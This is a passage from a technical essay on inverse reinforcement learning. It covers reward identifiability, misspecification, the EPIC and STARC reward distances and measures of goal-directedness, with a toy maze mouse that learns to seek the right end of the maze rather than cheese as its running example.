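Each row starts from the same prior. If every turn is to the right, the evidence outweighs the prior at the fourth turn, so a few turns are enough to outweigh even a strong prior.

How quickly the odds shift depends on β. An observer who assumed a clumsier mouse, with β = ln 3 and a 75% chance of the favoured turn, would get a ratio of 3⁸ = 6,561 from the ten levels and finish at less than 7 to 1 for "right end". With β = ln 99, and so a 99% chance, the ratio would be about 9 × 10¹⁵. All three observers end up favouring the same reward, but with very different confidence. The training levels can help to estimate β, because under either reward the mouse takes the favoured turn there nine times in ten,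 which is evidence for β = ln 9. Using that value for the new levels also assumes that β stays the same, which is a mild assumption for this mouse.

Choosing a prior is harder when the candidates are all possible rewards instead of just two. Ramachandran and Amir proposed treating every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that this uniform prior favours some policies over others. For example, suppose a mouse can leave by a door at once or enter a room with two more doors, and under the prior, each door's reward is drawn independently from the same range. Each door is the best one time in three, so before watching the mouse, the observer must give odds of 2 to 1 that an optimal mouse enters the room.

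### Separating the planner from the reward

So far the observer has known the behaviour model and inferred the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where both are unknown. They call the behaviour model a planner, a function p that turns a reward R into a policy. The observer sees only the policy p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it.

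An agent's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns the reward into the policy, because a planner can ignore its input and always return the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann list other degenerate pairs of planner and reward. One combines a planner that greedily maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. Another combines a planner that greedily minimises immediate reward with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does. Any sensible pair can also be reversed without changing the policy, by negating the reward and using a planner that pursues the opposite of the reward it receives.

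When the cheese is on the left, a mouse with the reward "right end" and β = ln 9 turns right with probability 9/10. A mouse with the reward "cheese" and β = −ln 9 gives the left turn a weight of 1/9 and the right turn a weight of 1, so it also turns right with probability 9/10. An observer who sees only levels with the cheese on the left cannot tell whether a mouse is competently pursuing the right end or values cheese and is systematically bad at getting it.

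Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations does not solve this problem. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour already contains enough information to compute the policy, and a few more lines of code produce the degenerate pairs from the policy. The degenerate pairs therefore cannot be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both signs also takes very little code, so the reversed version of a sensible pair is about as simple as the original.

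They also argue that a sensible account of a human would be much longer. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it does so more for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture that depends on human irrationality being complicated. It is weaker for the mouse, whose sensible description ("right end", β = ln 9) is very short. Simplicity might then not rule out the sensible pair, but it would still not favour that pair over its mirror image.

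People still judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

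### When the behaviour model is slightly wrong

Assuming that the agent is roughly rational rules out the perverse planners, but the remaining model will still be wrong in its details. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the standard models tolerate, given unlimited data. Which errors are tolerable depends on what the observer wants to use the inferred reward for.

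If the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and the maximum causal entropy model tolerates a wrong weight α. If the reward only has to identify the best policies, the Boltzmann model works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The perfect optimality model tolerates no error in either case.

The mouse from the Q-learning example errs at random, with ε = 0.1, so the Boltzmann model describes it incorrectly. This does no harm at the usual fork. At the fork with three exits, the mouse would take the exit with the half piece and the empty exit equally often. An observer using the Boltzmann model would correctly identify the best exit but wrongly infer that the other two are worth the same to the mouse.

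None of the three models can guarantee the right reward if the observer is wrong about the discount γ or about how actions lead to new states. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite order. However small the error in the discount, none of the models can guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. This worst-case result contradicts what Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022, that a nearly correct discount and nearly correct transitions would give a nearly correct reward.

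The mechanism needs only three states, with an agent that travels from a start to a goal either directly or through a waypoint. Any reward for this task can be altered by adding 900 for reaching the waypoint and subtracting 1,000 for the step after it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later loss counts for 900 at the start and the two changes cancel, so an observer who assumes 0.9 cannot tell the altered reward from the original. With γ = 0.89, the loss counts for only 890, so the waypoint route gains 10, which can change which route is better if the original rewards are around 1. The observer may therefore report a reward under which the wrong route is optimal at the agent's real discount factor.

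Small errors in the observed policy can be as damaging, because mice with opposite goals can behave almost identically. With β = ln 9, a mouse that values the right end at 0.001 turns right about 50.05% of the time, and one that values the left end at 0.001 turns right about 49.95% of the time. Skalse and Abate do not find such tiny rewards very worrying in themselves, but they prove that excluding small rewards does not restore the guarantee.

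These are worst-case results, and a single pair of rewards is enough to produce them. Restricting the candidate rewards can remove such pairs. For instance, if the reward comes from a single kind of step, a wrong discount no longer matters, because it doesn't change which policies are best. The problem is even less of a concern for the mouse, since its levels end after one turn. But experiments suggest that the problem is real for more complicated agents. Skalse and Abate cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong behaviour models can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce these errors.

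Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume less in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, and do without action probabilities. The observer declares a limit on how far each demonstrator's expected return falls short of the best possible, and the method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. On levels with the cheese on the left, the mouse falls short by 0.1 under "right end" and by 0.9 under "cheese". A limit of 0.1 therefore keeps "right end" and excludes both "cheese" and the mirror image of "right end", under which the mouse also falls short by 0.9. The declared limit acts as a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

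Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of rewards that remain possible. Kim and colleagues prove that this set can come close to the correct one if the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough, even if none of them is nearly optimal. A demonstrator rules out a badly wrong reward when it is already at its limit under a correct reward and would exceed that limit under the wrong one. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which a maximum-entropy method retains a substantial error while their own bound becomes arbitrarily small. Maximum-entropy methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, which may be a common mistake.

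The guarantees hold only if the declared limits are true. A limit that is too strict can exclude the real reward, and one that is too generous excludes very little. For example, a limit of 0.9 would exclude neither of the mouse's rewards. A reward that is the same everywhere is never excluded, because no behaviour falls short under it. The method therefore needs further rules for choosing among the remaining rewards.

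### Testing assumptions about rationality

An observer can test a behaviour model because models that agree in one situation often disagree in another. Trained agents are convenient to test, since researchers can run them in any level they build. For example, doubling the value of the cheese from 1 to 2 distinguishes random errors from Boltzmann errors. A cheese-seeking mouse that errs at random keeps its success rate of 0.9, while one that follows the Boltzmann policy with β = ln 9 improves to 81/82, or about 0.99.

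The sign of β is testable too. "Right end" with β = ln 9 and "cheese" with β = −ln 9 make the same predictions when the cheese is on the left, but in a training level the probability of a right turn is 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second, so each right turn favours "right end" by 9 to 1. Training levels cannot separate the two rewards if the mouse is competent under both, but they can rule out the hypothesis that the mouse values cheese and consistently avoids it.

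Armstrong and Mindermann would reply that watching an agent in more situations does not always help, because reversing the signs of both the reward and β leaves the predictions the same in every level. This matters little to someone who only wants to predict what the mouse will do, but they are concerned with machines that infer a person's reward in order to serve it, where getting the sign wrong would be disastrous.

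An observer could also keep "cheese" as the agent's supposed goal by making β positive when the cheese is on the right and negative when it is on the left. This fits every level so far, but it predicts nothing about a new kind of level until someone chooses a β for it. "Right end" with a single β does make a prediction there, which could be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a similar test for separating true goals from spurious ones. They would intervene on the agent's situation and see which goal still predicts its behaviour, but they leave this to future research.

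Even this test would not distinguish a mouse that seeks the right end from one that seeks cheese and always believes the cheese is on the right. Only evidence from inside the network could tell them apart.

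## Which rewards behaviour can tell apart, and how far apart they are

Almost any behaviour fits some reward perfectly, so showing that a trained agent acts as if it had an internal reward is uninformative. To learn something, an observer must find out which rewards the behaviour rules out and how much the remaining ones differ from the training reward.

### A reward for every policy

Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function ν that assigns a number to each state. Set β = 1, so that the size of the reward alone determines how sharply the agent chooses. Then the reward

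r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)]

makes π soft-optimal, which means that the soft Bellman equations turn this reward into exactly that policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this for any choice of ν.

The main step is short. Guess that the soft value of each state is ν(s). An action's soft value is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so

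Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] = ln π(a | s) + ν(s).

The soft value of the state is then

V_soft(s) = ln Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a)) = ν(s) + ln Σ π(a | s) = ν(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. The guess is consistent, and the resulting policy, exp(Q_soft − V_soft), is π. No other values solve the equations. If two solutions differed by D at the state where they disagree most, they could differ by at most γD after one pass through the equations, since later values count only after multiplication by γ. With γ below 1, D has to be 0.

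These are the only rewards that make π soft-optimal. Any such reward has a soft value function, and using that function as ν recovers the reward.

The mouse's levels end after one turn, so ν is one free number for each kind of level. With ν = 0, the reward is ln 0.9, about −0.105, for a right turn and ln 0.1, about −2.303, for a left turn. They differ by ln 9, about 2.197, which is the mouse's β. Setting ν to 2.303 changes the two rewards to 2.197 and 0, which is the reward "right end" multiplied by β.

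The same recipe produces a reward for a mouse that tosses a coin, or for one that turns left only when the walls are green. Cao and colleagues explain by counting why different rewards can fit the same policy. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to determine, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers. A perfect maximiser's policy leaves even more undetermined, because it shows only which actions are best, not by how much.

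In a task with several steps, ν can also move reward between steps. In the earlier maze with a safe room and a risky room, a soft-optimal mouse that wants cheese enters the safe room with probability 18/28. With ν = 0, the formula explains the same behaviour differently. The mouse prefers the door to the safe room (reward ln(18/28), about −0.44) to the other door (ln(10/28), about −1.03), and what lies behind the doors doesn't affect its choice. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that agents are short-sighted in this way.

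Nobody could tell which explanation is right by watching the mouse in this maze, however long they watched. But if someone swaps the rooms behind the doors, a mouse that wants cheese will now prefer the other door, while a mouse that likes the door itself will keep using the same one.

Economists want to know people's rewards for the same reason. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which had taxed new cars heavily for so long that past behaviour revealed little about what people would do under a lower tax. The study estimated car owners' preferences and used them to compute behaviour under other tax rates. Such a prediction can be wrong if the wrong reward is chosen, because rewards that imply exactly the same past behaviour can imply different behaviour under the new tax.

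### Differences that no behaviour reveals

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why behaviour fails to determine a reward. One is representational ambiguity, where two rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment, so they express the same preferences. In Amin and Singh's setup, which attaches rewards to states, an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states behaves like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 only changes the units. An observer can remove this ambiguity by convention, for instance by rescaling every reward to run from 0 to 1. The exception is a reward that is the same in every state, which, as before, no observation can exclude.

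The ambiguity is wider if the reward can depend on the whole step from one state to the next. Give each state s a number Φ(s), known as its potential, and replace R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied this change, which they called potential-based shaping, and proved that it leaves the optimal policies as they were. Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms sum to

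[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

since every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on where the agent started, which its actions cannot affect. The earlier example of a traveller who gains 900 on reaching a waypoint and loses 1,000 on the next step is a case of shaping with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1,000 at the waypoint.

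If a task ends, the potential must be the same at every ending, or the shaping would reward the agent for finishing in one place rather than another. For the mouse, shaping can therefore only add the same number to both turns in a given kind of level, which is also the only change ν could make.

Designers use shaping to speed up training, by rewarding progress as well as success. It can encourage the wrong behaviour when the extra reward does not come from a potential. For example, a bonus for every step towards the cheese, with no penalty for stepping away, would reward a mouse for running back and forth. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, any change that is not potential-based can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment.

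Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any that the observer has tried. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path allows it. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour with the walls in their original places.

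An observer can't tell from the training levels alone whether the mouse's reward is "cheese" or "right end". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the starting situations and the effects of actions stay fixed, a soft-optimal agent's behaviour identifies its reward up to shaping and arbitrary changes in situations that have probability zero. Levels with the cheese on the left have probability zero in training, so the reward there could be anything.

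### What further environments add

Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere needs few new environments to remove experimental ambiguity. To compare two states, the experimenter lets the agent stay where it is or move to the other state, and observes which it chooses. One environment can hold many such comparisons at once, so each environment halves the list of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying in some third state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The odds at that point give the third state's reward relative to the two extremes. For d states and a precision of ε, the number of environments grows as log(d/ε). With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough.

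Real experimenters have less power. In a simulation, Amin and Singh could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze, where one square had a reward of 10, five squares had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried to infer the rewards from one maze at a time, repeating this for 100 mazes and several settings of a standard method. Even the best attempt was wrong by more than 5 on some square. When they instead chose a series of mazes, each meant to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, they identified the rewards effectively.

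Two environments can be enough to recover the reward if the agent is soft-optimal rather than perfect. Cao and colleagues consider two agents who have the same reward but face different discounts or different effects of their actions. The formula for r holds in both environments, though the policy and the function ν differ. Setting the two expressions for r equal gives one linear equation for each state and action. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

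The maze with the swapped rooms illustrates the equations. Before the swap, the mouse's preference for the first door, measured in log odds, is ln 1.8, or about 0.59. This is the sum of its liking for the door and its liking for the room behind it. After the swap, the preference is its liking for the door minus its liking for that same room, which is now behind the other door. If the preference becomes −0.59, the mouse cares only about the rooms. If it stays at 0.59, the mouse cares only about the doors, and if it falls to 0, the mouse cares equally about both.

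The equations may also have no solution. With more than two actions in each state, there are more equations than unknowns, and two arbitrary policies usually have no reward in common. Some reward always explains a single policy, but there may be no single reward that explains an agent's behaviour in several environments. Observing the agent in several environments can therefore refute the claim that it has an internal reward.

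Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the condition that the environments "differ enough" with an equivalent one that is easier to check. They put the coefficients of the equations in a matrix with 2n columns, n for the unknown values in each environment. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix (the number of linearly independent columns) is 2n − 1. The rank cannot reach 2n because behaviour cannot reveal the constant.

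Rolland and colleagues also show that identifying the reward is easier if it must be a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the mouse's reward is w₁ × "cheese" + w₂ × "right end", again with β = 1. In the training levels, a right turn earns both rewards and a left turn earns neither, so 9 right turns in 10 show only that w₁ + w₂ = ln 9. With the cheese on the left, a right turn earns w₂ and a left turn earns w₁, so the same 9 right turns in 10 show that w₂ − w₁ = ln 9. Together, the two kinds of level identify the reward as w₁ = 0 and w₂ = ln 9, provided that the list of features includes the one the mouse values.

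Rolland and colleagues prove that behaviour cannot identify the full reward, however many environments are observed, if the situation includes an exogenous variable. Such a variable changes independently of the agent's actions, as the weather or the stock market might. The cheese's position is exogenous for the mouse. The mouse might love or hate levels with the cheese on the left, but its turns would not show this because it cannot choose its level. This preference is not needed to predict the mouse's turns, but it would matter if the mouse later gained a way to move the cheese.

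*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this observation into a general rule. A source of data may leave the reward ambiguous, but the ambiguity does not matter for a given use if every change to the reward that would leave the data the same also makes no difference to that use. By this standard, the training levels are enough to predict what the mouse does in training, but not what it does when the cheese moves.

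### Choosing one reward from the feasible set

The feasible set of a policy is the set of all rewards that fit the policy under a given behaviour model. For a soft-optimal policy, varying ν in the formula for r gives exactly this set. An observer who needs a single reward and cannot collect more data has to choose one from the set by some standard other than fit to the policy.

One standard is simplicity. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) study rewards that can change over time, where the ambiguity is even greater because a new free function enters at every step. They look for the feasible reward that changes least often, or the one that needs the fewest features. Their method for the first problem is efficient and exact. It starts at the end of the task and extends each period of constant reward backwards as far as the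 policy allows. Another standard is statistical convenience. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks a feasible reward by least squares, weighting situations by how often the agent meets them, so for the mouse, levels that never occurred in training would have no weight.

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer wants to use the reward to reproduce the agent's intended behaviour in a new environment. They sort existing methods into three groups. "Best-case" methods choose any feasible reward, relying on it being the right one. "Worst-case" methods choose the policy that minimises the largest possible loss across all feasible rewards. "On-average" methods minimise the average loss across those rewards.

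Suppose an observer has seen the mouse only in training and must program a second mouse for levels with the cheese on the left. The candidate rewards are "cheese" and "right end". A best-case method picks one of them and may be completely wrong. A worst-case method programs the mouse to choose its direction at the fork by coin toss, which loses half of the available reward whichever candidate is true. Under an on-average method that weights the two equally, every policy has the same average loss, so the method doesn't favour any policy.

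An observer using an on-average method can compute the average of the candidate rewards, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid, and plan for that reward alone. This works because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over the candidates equals its return under the centroid.

The difficulty is in choosing the weights. If the observer adds a third candidate, "away from the left end", the average reward in the new levels becomes 2/3 for a right turn and 1/3 for a left turn, even though the observer has learned nothing new about the mouse. The uniform prior discussed earlier is biased in a similar way. Lazzati and Metelli propose weights that make the expert equally likely to show any policy before any demonstration is seen. They derive a formula for the resulting centroid under all three behaviour models and give a method for estimating it from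 recorded demonstrations alone.

Using the centroid is a reasonable default for someone who must act without further evidence, such as when a robot trained in a simulator has to work in the real world. Running a trained agent in a new level is a much better way to find out what it is after. The centroid reflects the observer's neutrality about situations nobody has seen, but the agent may prefer some of those situations to others.

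### EPIC

Subtracting one table of rewards from the other is a bad way to measure how far a candidate for the agent's reward is from the training reward. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 makes the difference very large without changing any preferences. The difference between a reward function with tiny values and its negative is small, even though their preferences are opposite.

Training an agent on each reward and comparing the agents' behaviour is not reliable either. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C second. Agents trained on either reward go to A. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, which the user likes least.

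Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares the rewards directly. Its first step removes any shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random from distributions the observer chooses. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′. These terms exactly cancel the effect of shaping that raises the potential of either state. The last term removes any constant, so two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same C(R).

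The second step draws many transitions from a coverage distribution, which the observer also chooses, and computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The third step converts the correlation into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the distance, because correlation does not depend on scale.

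In the mouse's one-step levels, removing the shaping means subtracting each level's mean reward. This mean is 0.5 for both candidates if the two turns are weighted equally.

| Adjusted reward | Cheese on the right: right turn, left turn | Cheese on the left: right turn, left turn |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheese" | +0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, +0.5 |
| "Right end" | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 |

If the cheese is always on the right, the rows match, so ρ = 1 and the distance is 0. If it is always on the left, ρ = −1 and the distance is 1. If it is on either side equally often, the agreements and disagreements cancel, so ρ = 0 and the distance is 0.71. In general, if the cheese is on the left in a fraction p of the levels, ρ = 1 − 2p and the distance is √p. The distance between the mouse's two rewards therefore depends on which situations the observer counts and how heavily.

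The earlier method of plotting episodes' scores under two rewards against each other does not remove shaping, so shaping can greatly change the distance it measures. Suppose both of the mouse's rewards also include a bonus of 10 for every level with the cheese on the left, whichever way the mouse turns. The bonus affects no decision, but if the cheese is on each side equally often, it raises the correlation between the scores from 0 to 0.99 and shrinks the distance from 0.71 to 0.07. Gleave and colleagues show that whenever the starting state varies, shaping can bring the distance measured this way arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1.

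EPIC can also detect differences between rewards that would not show in behaviour in one environment. For a small grid, Gleave and colleagues defined two rewards that favour the same path when every move succeeds. One includes a cliff with a heavy penalty, so its best path changes if the agent sometimes slips. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

The method's weak point is the choice of coverage distribution, and Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to exploit it. In their task, a point has to travel around a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random movement and only 0.00005 on an expert's transitions, because neither the random mover nor the expert was likely to visit the spot. The distance was 0.40 on transitions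 from a mixture of the two, which was more likely to reach the spot because it got around the wall and then wandered. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4 under the true reward, while an agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

The same problem arises in the mouse example, where an observer who draws transitions only from the training levels will measure a distance of 0 between the "cheese" and "right end" rewards, whatever formula they use.

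In the same experiment, EPIC predicted well how useful a learned reward would be. Gleave and colleagues learned two rewards, one from labels and one from comparisons, that were within 0.07 of the true reward. Agents trained on them scored about −5.5. Two other rewards, inferred from demonstrations with an adversarial form of inverse reinforcement learning, were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and new agents trained on them scored −27 and −31. Yet the policies learned alongside these inferred rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as the best. The inferred rewards were adequate for the paths those policies took but misleading elsewhere. This is a good reason not to treat a reward as an agent's goal just because it fits the agent's behaviour.

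Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much reward an agent can lose. If one agent acts optimally for R_A and another for R_B, the second agent's shortfall under R_A is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖ measures the typical size of the reward and K is a number large enough that neither agent makes any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. If an agent meets situations that the coverage distribution leaves out, no such K exists and the guarantee lapses.

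For the mouse, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. When the cheese is on either side equally often, K is 2, the size of "cheese" is 0.71 and D is 0.71, which gives a limit of 16 pieces of cheese per level, although no mouse can lose more than 1. The limit drops below 1 only when fewer than about 1 level in 500 has the cheese on the left. The theorem shows that the loss goes to zero as the distance does, but the experiments are better evidence that moderate distances are informative.

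### STARC

EPIC is designed not to depend on how the environment works, so that a comparison remains valid if the environment changes. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that this makes EPIC a poor guide to lost reward in any particular environment. Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), accounts for the effects of actions.

Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by three kinds of change. Two of these are shaping and multiplication by a positive number. The third moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing their average. For example, if a turn leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each room is equivalent to a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other. A STARC distance removes the first and third kinds of change by putting each reward in a standard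 form, divides by the size of the result to remove the scale, and measures how far apart the two results are. One standard form is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the state that the action really leads to and V is the value function of some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. For the mouse this again means subtracting 0.5 from each reward.

Skalse and colleagues require a good distance to have two properties, which they state in terms of regret, or lost reward. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under R₁. Suppose an agent changes from π₁ to π₂, and R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that the change never costs more, under R₁, than

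U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

A distance is complete if there is also a constant L such that some change of this kind causes a loss of at least L times the same product. With a sound and complete distance, two rewards are close exactly when optimising one can cause only a small loss as measured by the other. Every STARC distance is sound and complete, and any other distance that is both differs from a STARC distance only by bounded factors.

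This standard is stricter than EPIC's because it covers all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones. In the mouse example, suppose the cheese is on either side equally often, R₁ is "cheese" and R₂ is "right end". A mouse that always finds the cheese reaches the right end half the time, and so does a mouse that always avoids it. A training process that rewards only the right end would therefore score both mice equally, even though the second never gets the cheese.

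Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound. It does have a bound that covers all pairs of policies, but the bound depends on the overall size of the reward, which can be far greater than the difference between the best and worst returns an agent can achieve. Suppose the cheese is always on the left, and the maze has a cellar that no turn can reach. The rewards "cheese" and "right end" both give 10 for the cellar. If the left end, the right end and the cellar are weighted equally, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is only 0.09, even though they rank the two reachable ends in opposite order. A STARC distance averages over where each turn leads, so the cellar has no effect on it.

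Gleave and colleagues partly answered this objection in their original paper. A distance that must work in every environment cannot set a lower limit on lost reward, because in some environments the agent's actions make no difference. The two rewards would also largely agree if someone later opened the cellar. EPIC therefore suits an observer who does not know which environment the agent will operate in, while STARC suits one who does.

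Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and lost reward was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC distance computed in the most similar way. Measuring size and distance differently raised the STARC figure to 0.873, while a poor choice of measures lowered EPIC's to 0.052.

The guarantees are also of limited use because the distance may not depend on how often each kind of level occurs. If both kinds can occur, a STARC distance that uses ordinary Euclidean length puts "cheese" and "right end" 1.41 apart, on a scale where exact opposites are 2 apart. It is the same whether the cheese is on the left in half of the levels or in one level in a million. The theorems still hold because U and L can be different in each environment, but the distance alone is not enough to work out how much cheese an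 agent could miss by pursuing the right end instead. An observer who cares about frequency can choose a measure of length that gives common situations more weight.

These distances are all harder to estimate in large environments. Computing EPIC's adjusted reward exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025). Skalse and colleagues tried their method on a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, where the distance should be 0, and 1.71 between the true reward and its negative. The rewards in between came out in the expected order, so the ranking was usable, but the 0.90 was entirely estimation error and can't be read as the size of a gap.

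### Lost reward

If the designer wanted the mouse to find cheese, the simplest measure of the gap is how much cheese it misses. If the cheese is on the left in a fraction p of levels, the mouse finds it with probability 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p, or 0.9 − 0.8p. A cheese-seeker with the same β finds it with probability 0.9 in every level. Comparing the mouse with this cheese-seeker, rather than a perfect one, excludes the cheese that both would miss through random error.

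| Share of levels with the cheese on the left | EPIC distance | Cheese found by the mouse | Cheese found by the seeker | Cheese lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.892 | 0.9 | 0.008 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| All | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The cheese lost is 0.8 times the square of the EPIC distance, so the two measures always rank the cases in the same order, but the distance is much more sensitive to rare disagreements. When 1 level in 100 has the cheese on the left, the EPIC distance is a tenth of its maximum, while the mouse loses less than 1% of the cheese. A designer concerned with the average loss can reasonably ignore that, but one who fears a single bad outcome should pay more attention to the distance or look at the rare levels separately.

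Lost reward can be measured without inferring the mouse's own reward, but for the same reason it cannot show what the mouse is after. If the cheese is on each side equally often, a mouse that picks a side at random at every fork also finds it half the time, and so loses exactly as much reward as the mouse that always runs right.

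## When behaviour counts as pursuing a goal

Every behaviour fits some reward function perfectly, so a perfect fit is no reason to think an agent has a goal. A better test is whether the goal predicts behaviour that a description without goals would not predict. This idea comes from philosophy, and researchers have since built it into numerical measures.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) compares three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer predicts its behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer ignores the physical makeup and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want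 given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

Dennett calls a system "intentional" if this last strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and argues that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being predictable in this way. The strategy works on people and chess computers, and to some extent on clams and thermostats. It could have failed, as astrology does. Astrologers also have a method for making predictions about people, but their predictions come true only by luck or because they are vague.

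Dennett's basic rule is to ascribe the desires that a system ought to have. A mouse trained to find cheese ought to want cheese, so the rule predicts that it will turn left when it sees cheese on the left. That prediction is wrong nine times in ten. Dennett holds that unusual desires need a special story to explain them, and the mouse has one, because the cheese was on the right in every training level. A desire to reach the right end predicts the mouse's turns much better. But a habit of turning right predicts them equally well, and the intentional stance alone gives an observer no way to choose between the two descriptions.

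### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between descriptions into a calculation. A device is a rule that gives the probability of each action directly from what the system has observed and done so far. An agent is a reward combined with the random-error model, where ε is the probability of an error. The observer doesn't know which device or which reward to consider, so each side of the comparison is a mixture, meaning a weighted average over all the candidates:

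M_device = Σ w_d × P(actions | device d)

M_agent = Σ w_u × P(actions | reward u)

The weights in each mixture are prior probabilities that add up to 1. For each reward, Orseau and colleagues also average over all error rates ε from 0 to 1. They give the two mixtures a prior probability of ½ each, so by Bayes' rule

P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

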